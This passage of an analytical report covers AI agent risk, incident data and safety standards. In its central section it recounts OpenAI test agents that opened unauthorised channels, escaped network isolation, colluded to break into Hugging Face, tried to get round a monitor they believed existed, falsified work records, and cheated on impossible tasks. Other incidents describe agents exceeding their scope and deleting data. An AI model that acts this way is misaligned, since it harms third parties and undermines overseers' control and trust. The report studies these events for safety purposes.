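Railway responded by letting customers undo any deletion for 48 hours. Previously, some deletions had taken effect at once. The change makes an agent with the same access less dangerous, provided that someone notices a bad deletion in time. To use the figures from the payments example, suppose a permanent loss costs $99,000, a reversed one costs $250, and the owner notices nine in ten bad deletions within the 48 hours. The average bad deletion then costs about $10,100, and the confidence the owner needs in the agent falls from 99% to 91%. A clerk who caught nine in ten bad payments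 before they were made would have the same effect.

### Bouke's audit of 22 incidents

Individual incidents may be unusual, so Bouke looked for patterns across 22 of them from January 2025 to September 2026. The audit included only incidents reported by a developer, an evaluator or a public body, and none of the three described above are in it. Eighteen took place in evaluations or internal tests, and only one, apparently the Replit deletion, happened in ordinary use. Seven, including the intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face, involved several agents.

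| Finding | Incidents | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had an effect outside its authorised scope | 20 | Two were experiments designed to keep any effect inside a test environment |
| An environment meant to be isolated had open network access | 19 | Three had other weaknesses, such as permissions on live resources |
| The agent continued instead of stopping or asking for help | 13 | Five reports don't cover this, and four cases were mixed |
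| The agent couldn't complete its task within its limits | 6 | In nine cases nobody outside can tell whether it could have |

The four mixed cases show that agents sometimes do try to stop. Google's Gemini halted all three of its intrusions once it recognised that the target was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but the command to do so was misconfigured, and it tried to give up seven more times. Anyone who looked only at the outcome would have concluded that the agent refused to stop. The operator could have fixed the problem by supplying a working command, without changing the agent's aims.

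Developers are much more likely to investigate and publish an incident if something got past the safeguards, so the first row of the table doesn't mean that safeguards fail 20 times in 22. The reports also omit the number of out-of-scope attempts that the environment blocked, so readers can't use them to estimate how often agents try to overstep or how often they succeed.

The lower two counts are also uncertain. A second reader of the same reports agreed with the first in 77% of incidents about whether the agent had stopped, but in only 55% about whether the task was possible. Most disagreements about the tasks were over whether a report was clear enough to support any answer.

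### Complaints and published incidents

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) looked for failures in everyday use. They gathered 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, dated January 2025 to June 2026, and had a language model pick out those in which an agent handled a task in a way its user hadn't expected. The model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. In a check against human readers, about 95% of its labels were right, but it missed about a third of the failures.

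In 7.5% of the failures, the agent did work outside the requested task. In 4.2%, it took a consequential or hard-to-reverse action without asking, and in 1.2% it asked when it didn't need to. The largest category, at 15.4%, was agents that kept running without making progress, which usually wastes little more than time and money. In 0.8%, the agent left its assigned role. One user wanted only recommendations, but the agent began rewriting the document.

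Wang and colleagues used published incidents instead of users' own posts. They searched two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, and kept 695 incidents in which something went wrong between a system and the people using or encountering it. They defined "agent" broadly enough to include companion chatbots and Tesla's Autopilot. They classed an incident as low autonomy if the user was involved in each of the system's contributions, and as high autonomy if the system worked by itself between the times a person was involved.

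| Type of failure | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| The system went beyond what the user had delegated | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
| Nobody had a real chance to intervene in time | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| Someone tried to stop it or take over, and failed | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
| Nobody could effectively repair the harm | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |

One incident can appear in several rows. There is no category for failing to ask before a consequential action, though some of these cases appear in the second row. Systems exceeded their scope in the same share of incidents at both levels, but people were far more often too late to intervene when the system worked alone. That difference follows partly from the definitions, since a user who takes part in every step has more chances to object. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from such differences in numbers,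 because the collections contain only incidents that people chose to publicise.

The two studies give very different shares for exceeding scope, 7.5% and 38%, but both could be right. Reddit users complain about wasted money and ignored instructions, while the public collections focus on harm and controversy. The studies also define the category differently. Wang and colleagues count incidents, while Mittal and colleagues count separate failures within posts.

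### Why the reports give no failure rate

These shares don't measure the risk per run, because people report failures but seldom report runs in which nothing went wrong. If agents complete N runs, a fraction r of those runs fail, and people report a fraction q of the failures, there will be N × r × q reports. With 100 reports from 10 million runs, r is 1 in 100,000 if people report every failure, but 1 in 1,000 if they report only 1% of failures. For real agents, both N and q are unknown.

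Reports may not show which failures are most common. Mittal and colleagues gave 73 experienced users written examples of different failures and asked whether they had experienced each kind. Their answers had almost no correlation with how often those failures appeared on Reddit (0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1). Thirteen of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, yet nobody had mentioned it when asked to recall a failure. Participants also tended to rate the most serious kinds of failure as the hardest to notice, so people may be especially likely to miss them. These results are rough because each kind had only 14 to 17 ratings.

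The searches miss incidents too. When Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 records their search had passed over, 23 met their criteria. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents in the same two collections.

Bouke proposes that incident reports record whether the agent could have completed its task within its limits, whether it had a way to stop and used it, what allowed the effect, and when the event happened, was discovered and became public. These details would make incidents much easier to compare. To calculate an incident rate, developers would also have to publish how many runs their agents completed with the same access. Waymo can publish a crash rate because it counts every mile its cars drive, including the uneventful ones.

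## Evidence on many copies working at once

Seven of the 22 incidents that Bouke audited involved several agents, and in all seven the agents communicated through a channel that nobody had meant to give them. Companies already run thousands of copies of one model at once. A model may be trustworthy enough for one copy to do a job but not for a thousand copies to do it.

Running many copies of an AI at once can add risk in four ways. A rare failure gets more chances to happen. Every copy has the same flaws. One copy can pass an idea to the rest. Together, the copies may do too much, or work too quickly, for people to review. These problems need different remedies. For example, cutting the links between copies doesn't fix a flaw they all share.

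### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The most detailed evidence comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The test, called ExploitGym, involved tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without open internet access. Some found ways to message one another and reach the internet, and hundreds then took part, without human direction, in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

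OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and published Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents used the main message channel between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the intrusion. Roughly 95% of those involved were copies of an internal research model. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, though OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards for the test.

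| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training began leaving notes for one another | |
| 26 May | Agents used the notes to help them reach the internet | Around this time, an internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Agents used a message channel during a security test | Staff investigated an alert and decided the test could continue |
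| 4–7 July | Heavy activity by agents caused an outage | It replaced the affected service, which erased the messages, and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Agents set up new channels | |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems | |
| 17 July | | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether a breach announced the day before had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | Agents gained wide access to OpenAI's own research systems | A new alert led it to discover its agents' part in the breach |

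Almost ten weeks passed between the first request for help and the discovery. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the June alert, which came two weeks before the intrusion. OpenAI says its incident response leaders still didn't understand the significance of the messages in early July.

OpenAI also didn't stop the intrusion. Most of the agents on the channel, including the main organisers, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an unrelated process probably shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

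### Impossible tasks and long runs

OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the channel.

Bouke uses these figures to compare the two groups of tasks. Suppose the agents discussed 100 tasks. Then 93 of them came from the 198 never-solved tasks, which is 47% of that group, and 7 came from the other 700, which is 1%. A never-solved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up:

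(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

The ratio is the same whether the agents discussed 50 tasks or 200, because the number of tasks discussed cancels out. The calculation assumes that both of OpenAI's percentages refer to the same 898 tasks.

Agents with impossible tasks probably ran for longer, which gave them more time to find the channel, so they weren't necessarily 47 times as likely to overstep at each step. It is also unclear how many tasks were really impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate of 30–40%, but models have solved 78% of the tasks at least once. If both figures are right, some of those solutions must have used a method that the test didn't allow.

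OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the channel when it let them reason for longer. Bouke reads OpenAI's chart of seven reasoning-effort levels as showing almost no participation at the three lowest and a steady rise to about 7% at the highest.

More reasoning doesn't always have this effect. Bouke cites an experiment in which agents made no unauthorised tool calls in 840 runs at low or maximum effort. But those agents had tasks they could complete, and the software blocked the forbidden tools. They still tested the rules more often at maximum effort than at low effort. Long runs may therefore be most dangerous when the agent can't finish its task and its environment leaves a way around the rules. In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 cheated much less when it could report a faulty task and stop, so a similar option might have kept many of OpenAI's agents off the channel.

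### What the numbers contributed

Only one agent had to start the main channel. If one agent in 10,000 would start one, a company running a single agent would probably never see it happen, but a company running 30,000 independent agents would have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The tendency was probably more common than that here, because another group of agents had set up a different channel about six hours earlier, and the agent that started the main one didn't know about it.

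This repetition suggests that the copies share a flaw. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating and, in rare cases, for communicating through improvised channels. During one training run, unauthorised communication stayed about as common overall, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. Erasing the messages in July didn't remove the habits that had produced them, and the copies built new channels within two days of the tests resuming.

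The copies shared a mistaken belief too, and adding more copies didn't correct it. They had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an AI would examine the records of their work for signs of cheating. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers they had worked out improperly and received full marks. Hundreds of them spent days trying to get around the nonexistent check, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about it.

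The agents' messages then spread the plan and the willingness to take part. Six hours after the first message, 76 agents had posted on the main channel. On 11 July, about 20% of active agents were working on the intrusion when one of them confirmed a way into Hugging Face's systems. Participation soon passed 90%. The agents' reasoning shows that they knew the intrusion was out of scope. They joined because they wanted to help their peers and thought the results would be useful to the group. Their decision to join looks much more like an error of values than a mistake of skill.

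The channel also made limits on individual runs less effective. The agent that started it passed its notes to another copy, which had the same task but a much larger budget. That copy gave out hundreds of assignments, and some recipients passed work on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that began with this copy. Some agents near the end of their budgets gave up their own chance of success to run risky experiments for the rest. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

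The formula for independent copies, 1 − (1 − F)^N, leaves out this kind of help. Ideas also passed between different models. On 19 July, copies of another internal OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain access to OpenAI's systems.

The agents produced far more activity than people could read. The channel carried about 63,000 messages in five days, not counting files. One person spending 30 seconds on each would need about 13 working weeks. The investigators also had around 1,300 records of agents' work, many millions of tokens long. At least 96 of these records contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently as small tests. Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to do most of the reading, which cost about $400,000 in computing credits. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators couldn't fully check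 either.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, warn that groups of agents can overload oversight faster than people can intervene. Overload doesn't explain the decision on 27 June, because staff had investigated the alert and traced it to agents using an improvised channel. They had the important information but misjudged how serious it was.

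### Misaligned agents or poor oversight

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up to assess AI, treats the incident mainly as a warning about misalignment. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio says that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it came together in a real system. The panel adds that ending this incident does not ensure that people will keep control of more capable agents. Its summary of the full brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen.

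Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that this makes a failure of corporate oversight look like a technical mystery. They think the panel should have given more attention to the company's liability. They and the panel disagree less than the title suggests, since the panel also says the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked.

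Bouke's formula is e = a × b, where a is the agents' tendency to overstep and b is the environment that let them succeed. The panel emphasises a, and its critics emphasise b. The evidence supports both, since OpenAI's training had rewarded the wrong habits and its test environment had a way out. In the short term, the critics' point is more useful to a company, which can close a network connection much faster than it can retrain a model. But a company can close only the routes it knows about. If more capable agents find new routes, b will rise even though nobody has changed the environment, and the company will depend more on the agents' aims.

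OpenAI has since tested some of the safeguards it uses for customers. The models' tendency to attack systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with OpenAI's usual instructions and software. A second model that reviews sensitive actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run OpenAI tested. These results are preliminary, and the company ran the tests after it knew what to look for. A flag helps only if it blocks the action or someone responds properly.

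### Teams that complete their tasks

Large numbers of agents don't always cause trouble. In September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). That is more than eight times as many agents as used the channel in July. A computer could check their proof, so mathematicians could accept it without trusting the agents' aims.

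However, agents can still act unsafely while searching for an answer that is easy to check. A computer could also check the answers in ExploitGym, and agents given impossible tasks tried to fool the scoring. A company that trusts a correct proof from 10,000 agents may still need to know what else they did during those 88 hours.

To isolate the effect of teamwork, researchers need to compare a team of agents that share their findings with the same number of agents working separately, giving both groups the same total number of attempts. Few experiments approximate this comparison. Only 15 of the 102 evaluations that Bouke examined clearly involved several agents, and Bouke lists the comparison among the experiments still needed.

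Suppose an agent working alone has a 1% chance of overstepping during a run. Among ten independent agents, the chance that at least one oversteps is 9.6%. If at least one of ten communicating agents oversteps in 30% of trials, communication has roughly tripled the risk, while a rate of about 10% would mean it made no difference. The rate might also be lower than 9.6%, because agents can warn one another, as one did in *Agents of Chaos*. The researchers should include both possible and impossible tasks, since the July incident suggests that communication matters most when agents are stuck.

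### When numbers raise the trust a job demands

The need for such experiments is growing with the number of agents that companies can run. Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) estimates that worldwide capacity to run agents rose 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips, though Epoch AI expects growth to slow. The number of agents may have grown more slowly than capacity, since developers may use some of it for larger models or longer reasoning. But if agents take 4.6 times as many steps with the same access, they must overstep 4.6 times less often per step to keep the expected number of harmful effects the same. Companies are unlikely to increase the number of human reviewers that quickly.

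How much the number of copies matters depends on the job. Suppose a company gives 1,000 copies of an agent the bounded payment job, each with its own copy of a ledger. The extra copies add little risk as long as the ledgers stay sealed off from each other and from the real one, although an accountant will need some way to check all 1,000. If the copies instead draft payment lists for a clerk to approve, a clerk who would check one list carefully may approve hundreds without reading them. The advisory job then starts to demand almost as much trust as one in which the agents pay suppliers themselves.

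The open-world job changes the most. A thousand purchasing agents with bank access would have a thousand times as many chances to make a bad payment as one agent. If they shared notes, one agent's trick for getting around a spending limit could reach all the others before anyone noticed. A limit of $1,000 a day for each agent would still let them lose $1 million a day together. The company would need a limit on their combined spending and a way to stop all of them at once. OpenAI is building tools that can quickly halt whole groups of test runs.

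### When copies can check one another

Extra copies could also lower the trust a job demands if some of them checked the others' work. For example, one copy could propose payments, and two others could review them, with each payment needing approval from both. This works well only if the reviewers miss different things.

Copies of one model may not fail independently. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, when one of two copies failed a mission, the other also failed about 95% of the time, assuming both had the same failure rate. Failures also overlapped between models from different vendors, so mixing vendors doesn't guarantee independence.

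The table shows why this matters when each reviewer misses 10% of bad payments. In the last column, half of those misses come from a blind spot all the reviewers share, and the rest are independent.

| Reviewers | Bad payments that pass if misses are independent | Bad payments that pass with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 10 | Practically none | 5.0% |

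Each added reviewer cuts the risk tenfold if the reviewers are independent, but if they have the shared blind spot, a second reviewer roughly halves the risk and more reviewers barely reduce it further. A person or a simple program that checks each payment against an approved list may help more than another eight copies, because it is likely to miss different things than the copies do.

Reviewers can also come to share the views of the agents they review. Wijk and colleagues found that their AI assistants, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose record they were reading. The investigators couldn't rule out deliberate deception either, since other copies of the same model had joined the intrusion. OpenAI's reviewing model seems to have done better on some of the same runs, perhaps because it only had to judge individual actions. A company should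 therefore keep its reviewers off any channel the working agents use, and show the reviewers the proposed payment and the invoice but not the agent's argument for paying.

The company can measure how independent its reviewers are before it relies on them. It could plant 1,000 bad payments among genuine ones and have two reviewers check the whole batch separately. If each misses 100 of the bad payments and their misses are independent, about 10 will get past both. If 53 get past both, the reviewers probably share a blind spot like the one in the table, and the company should look for a different kind of check before adding a third copy.

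## Standards and laws that grade systems by reach and autonomy

Engineers and regulators matched safeguards to jobs long before AI agents existed. Their rules show which features of a job experienced people considered relevant. The rules don't prove those people were right, because a rule also reflects what is easy to check and what an industry will accept.

### Car functions

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in cars. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* explains that engineers list the ways each function could fail dangerously and score every failure on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, from E0 to E4, is how likely the car is to be in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. Controllability, from C0 to C3, is how hard it would be for the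 driver to prevent the harm.

Together the scores give an automotive safety integrity level, from A (the least demanding) to D. The table shows the part of the grid for the most severe injuries (S3), as reproduced in Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?*. QM (quality management) means that ordinary quality control is enough.

| Exposure | C1 (easy to control) | C2 | C3 (hard or impossible to control) |
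|---|---|---|---|
| E1 (very rare) | QM | QM | A |
| E2 | QM | A | B |
| E3 | A | B | C |
| E4 (common) | B | C | D |

If none of the three scores is zero, engineers can find any rating in the grid by adding them. A total of 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C, 10 gives D, and anything lower gives QM.

Suppose a fault could make a lane-keeping system steer into oncoming traffic. A head-on crash can kill, so severity is 3. Drivers use two-way roads on most journeys, so exposure is 4. If most drivers have their hands on the wheel and could steer back in time, controllability is 2, and the total of 9 gives level C. If few drivers could react in time, controllability is 3 and the level rises to D. The carmaker could lower the level from D to B by letting the system run only in conditions that drivers seldom meet, which reduces exposure to 2.

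Controllability measures how effective a human check is, based on whether the driver could correct the failure and not just on whether a driver is present. But the scale stops at C3, so a driver who has no time to react gets the same score as an empty driver's seat, such as a Waymo's.

A higher level requires more rigorous design and testing. The standard sets target rates for random hardware faults, and at level D a dangerous fault should occur less than once in 100 million hours of operation. Software, which an AI's values resemble more than they resemble hardware, has no equivalent target because it doesn't wear out at random. Engineers rely on strict development methods instead.

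The scores also depend on judgement. Synopsys, which sells software to carmakers, points out that the definitions use words such as "usually", which could mean 60% of the time or 90%. A one-point difference on any scale can change the level, so SAE International's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023) gives engineers a method and example results for systems that control a car's motion.

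### Medical software

In 2014, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, proposed a scheme for medical software that distinguishes advising from acting. The FDA's *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device* describes its four categories, from I (lowest impact) to IV. The category depends on how serious the patient's condition is and what the software's output is for.

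JD Supra, a legal news site, describes three uses of medical software. Software informs care if it sets out treatment options or gathers relevant data. It drives care if it spots early signs of disease or helps a clinician reach a diagnosis or use a treatment safely. The highest use is to diagnose or treat the patient.

| Patient's condition | Informs care | Drives care | Diagnoses or treats |
|---|---|---|---|
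| Critical | II | III | IV |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Not serious | I | I | II |

Software that only informs a doctor about a critical illness is in the same category as software that treats a minor one. The regulators therefore agreed with the critics of tool AI that advice can demand as much trust as action, at least when the advice carries sufficiently higher stakes.

The scheme leaves product requirements to national regulators, who generally ask for stronger evidence in the higher categories. It also takes the software's intended use as given, although clinicians may come to rely on the software more. When Penda Health coached its clinicians to resolve more of the AI's warnings, the tool gained influence over treatment while its official purpose stayed the same. A follow-up from IMDRF (2025) adds a more detailed way to link a product's features to particular risks.

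### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot designed to move an AI from advising on prescriptions to issuing them. The AI belongs to Doctronic, a health technology company, and handles 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of medicines a clinician has already prescribed. It can't start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the number of permitted drugs as 191.

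A patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle. The AI checks a national prescription database for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health. It approves the renewal if the case fits the guidelines, and passes the case to a doctor if it doesn't or if the patient asks for a person.

Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, divides human review into three phases.

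| Phase | Doctors' review | Who makes the decision |
|---|---|---|
| First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | A doctor |
| Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards | The AI, though a pharmacist can refer it to a doctor |
| After that | 5–10% of renewals each month | The AI, though a pharmacist can refer it to a doctor |

Utah later made the first phase stricter. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines must now reach 250 prescriptions and get the office's approval before it can advance. Utah also removed two drugs from the list.

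The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the plan and in April 2026 asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, warning that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians added that a renewal request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. Each renewal might look reasonable while harm builds up over a series of them. The agreement partly addresses this by limiting how many times a patient can renew a medicine before seeing a clinician, which in effect caps the unsupervised run. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, and the pilot continued.

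The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, so the AI had not yet issued a renewal on its own. In the first five months, it recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and asked for more information about the rest. Doctors considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and the rest too cautious. Overall, the AI and the first doctor agreed in about 85% of cases (0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69).

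Fierce Healthcare also reports a higher figure, with either the first doctor or a second one approving 97% of the recommended renewals. But the second doctor saw only the cases the first had questioned, so a second opinion could only raise the figure. Doctors also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem it hadn't asked about.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update published after about three months, mentions no reports of serious safety incidents. This is reassuring about the AI and the doctor together, but it is weak evidence about the AI alone, because a doctor could stop every bad renewal. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, and the state did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited.

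In a similar pilot, Utah requires Legion Health's AI, which renews psychiatric medicines, to agree with doctors on more than 98% of its first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. This allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. Doctronic's agreement lists how often its AI matches doctors as a benchmark but sets no minimum. Its 91% rate would not meet Legion's minimums if both companies counted the same way.

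The third phase protects patients much less than the first. Suppose the AI issues 10,000 renewals a month and ten of them are harmful. A random 5% sample would miss all ten about 60% of the time, and a 10% sample 35% of the time. Even when reviewers find a harmful renewal, the patient may already have taken the pills.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals, since doctors had found it too cautious. That would help patients who are waiting for medicine, but the system would also stop safely less often. State officials took nearly the opposite view. They wrote in their published data sheet, quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, that caution was welcome in a new system and that they were in no hurry to reduce it.

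In October 2026 Utah went further with another company, Nolla Health, and approved the first pilot in which an AI writes initial prescriptions, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The system may diagnose and treat only mild acne, using creams and other topical medicines from an approved list, and it too has three stages of review by doctors. Utah says it becomes less willing to test a use as the possible harm grows and becomes harder to undo.

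### Rules for general-purpose AI

A general-purpose model can have thousands of jobs, and its developer may not know what they are, so the European Union's AI Act grades the model itself. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model has this status if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can designate other models using criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's autonomy, how easily it scales, which tools it can access and how many people use it. The Act has only one such grade, so a model slightly over the threshold carries the same legal duties as one far beyond it.

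The EU's Code of Practice, published in 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet these duties. Under its safety and security chapter, they must consider which tools, computing power and physical systems a model can reach, how much human oversight it has, and whether it can run in parallel or interact with other models. Harm that is hard to reverse counts as a sign of systemic risk. Developers must also define tiers of risk and plan safeguards for each.

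The law restricts the job more directly for uses that the Act classes as high-risk. Safin and Balta point out that the Act requires human oversight of these uses, which restricts a system's autonomy, while EU data protection law limits what information a system may access, which restricts its reach.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published by the government in January 2026, is voluntary and closer to this report's approach. It recommends that companies assess each agent by what sensitive data and outside systems it can access, whether it can change things or only read them, whether its actions are reversible, how autonomous it is and how complex its task is. It also recommends tighter permissions for riskier agents and more points at which a person must approve an action, particularly an irreversible one. The framework doesn't convert these factors into a score,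 so two companies could assess the same purchasing agent differently.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates. To get one, a developer would give an outside body a working copy of its agent and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent acts at a stated level of autonomy and no higher. The body would run its own private tests before issuing a certificate. Agents at the top two levels, where the user only approves or observes, could face more rigorous tests of their long-term planning.

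To find an agent's level, testers would first have it try a set of tasks alone. If it failed, they would add approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it reached a chosen success rate. This measures how much help the agent needs, which depends largely on its capability. A very capable agent that always asks before paying a supplier might pass every task alone and so count as fully autonomous, even though the paper's central claim is that autonomy and capability are separate. The certificate also wouldn't show that the agent's actions were good ones. According to the paper, an agent that needs only a single click from a user to do something harmful may be about as risky as one that needs no click.

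### Developers' arguments from limited access

Developers also grade their own systems. Anthropic's first sabotage risk report, published in October 2025, assessed whether its model Claude Opus 4 might undermine people's work or escape their control with catastrophic results. It concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. Anthropic argued that the model probably had no consistent dangerous goals and lacked the skill to carry out complex sabotage undetected. It didn't consider those two points sufficient, so it also examined specific routes to harm, such as the model copying itself out of the company, and the security and monitoring meant to block them.

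Doctronic relied on limits even more heavily. Its application to Utah described renewals "on a limited basis" as lower-risk encounters that could receive less regulatory scrutiny. It also cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. The study compared recommendations, but the pilot's later phases would let the AI act.

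A safety argument based on a system's limited access is easier to check than one based on a model's goals, because an auditor can test whether the system is able to prescribe an opioid or send a large file. The argument fails if the limits have a gap. OpenAI meant its ExploitGym agents to have no open internet access, but any risk assessment that relied on this would have been wrong. The argument also has to be redone whenever the system's job changes.

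### Which drivers the schemes count

The table compares how each scheme treats the features that raise the trust a job demands.

| Scheme | Access | Autonomy | Running time | Copies | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Through the situations in which a function operates | As controllability | No | No | Through the severity of injury |
| Medical software | No | As the use of the output | No | No | Through the patient's condition |
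| Utah's pilot | List of permitted drugs | Phases of review | Limit on renewals between visits | No | Guides which uses the state will test |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Yes | Mainly as planning ability | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore's framework | Yes | Yes | No | Partly, as interacting agents | Yes |
| Autonomy certificates | Fixed by the certificate | Yes | No | No | No |

All six schemes include how much a person is involved, and most also include access and the harm a failure could do. This agreement is some evidence that these factors matter, though the newer schemes drew on the older ones. Ratings under ISO 26262 depend partly on whether a driver could actually prevent the harm, while most of the other schemes classify the person's role. That role alone is a poor measure of protection, since Yan's volunteers approved many out-of-scope actions.

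Four of the six schemes ignore running time and four ignore the number of copies, more than ignore any other factor. In Bouke's model, doubling either one roughly doubles a small risk. Yet under most of these schemes, a company could move a purchasing agent from daily to quarterly review, or run 100 copies of it, without changing its grade. Ignoring running time makes sense for a car function, because a driver normally supervises it continuously, and for software that gives a doctor one answer at a time, but it makes much less sense for agents.

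Regulators could borrow Utah's solution and limit how much an agent may do between reviews. A limit on consequential actions, such as payments or deletions, would work better than a limit in hours, since the PocketOS agent deleted a database in nine seconds. Safin and Balta's scale of agency would help to define these actions. Its top two levels separate changes that are easy to undo, such as a draft record, from those that are hard to undo, such as a payment or a final submission.

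### No measure to set against the grade

A grade is most useful when people can tell whether a system meets it. An engineer can compare the hardware failure rate of a level D function with the target. But no accepted test shows whether an AI purchasing agent with the highest grade for access and autonomy has good enough aims, and standard alignment tests have missed even deliberate misalignment.

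The schemes use other measures as stand-ins for a system's priorities. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to define their risk tiers by capability and lets them include a model's tendencies as well. Autonomy certificates would measure how much help an agent needs. Singapore's framework relies on tests and controls that each company chooses. These measures can all be useful, but a system could do well on any of them and still have the wrong priorities.

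Utah's pilot comes closest to measuring judgement, because doctors compare the AI's decisions with their own. This works because the job is narrow, doctors share a standard of good practice, and the pilot produces hundreds of similar cases. Doctors still disagree with one another, though, and according to slides from the State of Utah, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed among themselves. That makes it hard to tell a small error in the AI's priorities from an ordinary difference of opinion. Someone reviewing a purchasing agent would have fewer comparable cases and no agreed standard for many of them.

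### Access that changes daily

Critics of fixed levels also object on practical grounds that an agent's access can change much faster than anyone can grade it. A user can connect an agent to a new tool in minutes, whereas a carmaker can spend years developing a steering system. Under Feng and colleagues' proposal, a new tool or environment could invalidate an agent's certificate and force the developer to reapply, although minor updates might get a quicker review. A company that added one tool a week could need 52 renewals a year, and if it skipped them, the certificate would no longer describe its current agent.

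Michelle Mello of Stanford raises a related worry about Utah's pilot, one that TechTarget calls "scope creep". Once an organisation has accepted an AI system, the vendor may be able to change it substantially without the scrutiny it first received.

Rules can grade an agent's permissions instead of the agent itself. Utah's agreement with Doctronic allows renewals only for listed drugs, so a new model would still be unable to renew anything else, provided the software enforced the list. A company could set a maximum grade for its purchasing agent and have its software refuse any tool that would raise the agent above that grade. The agent could then gain a tool for reading invoices without review, but a tool for sending payments would require a new assessment.

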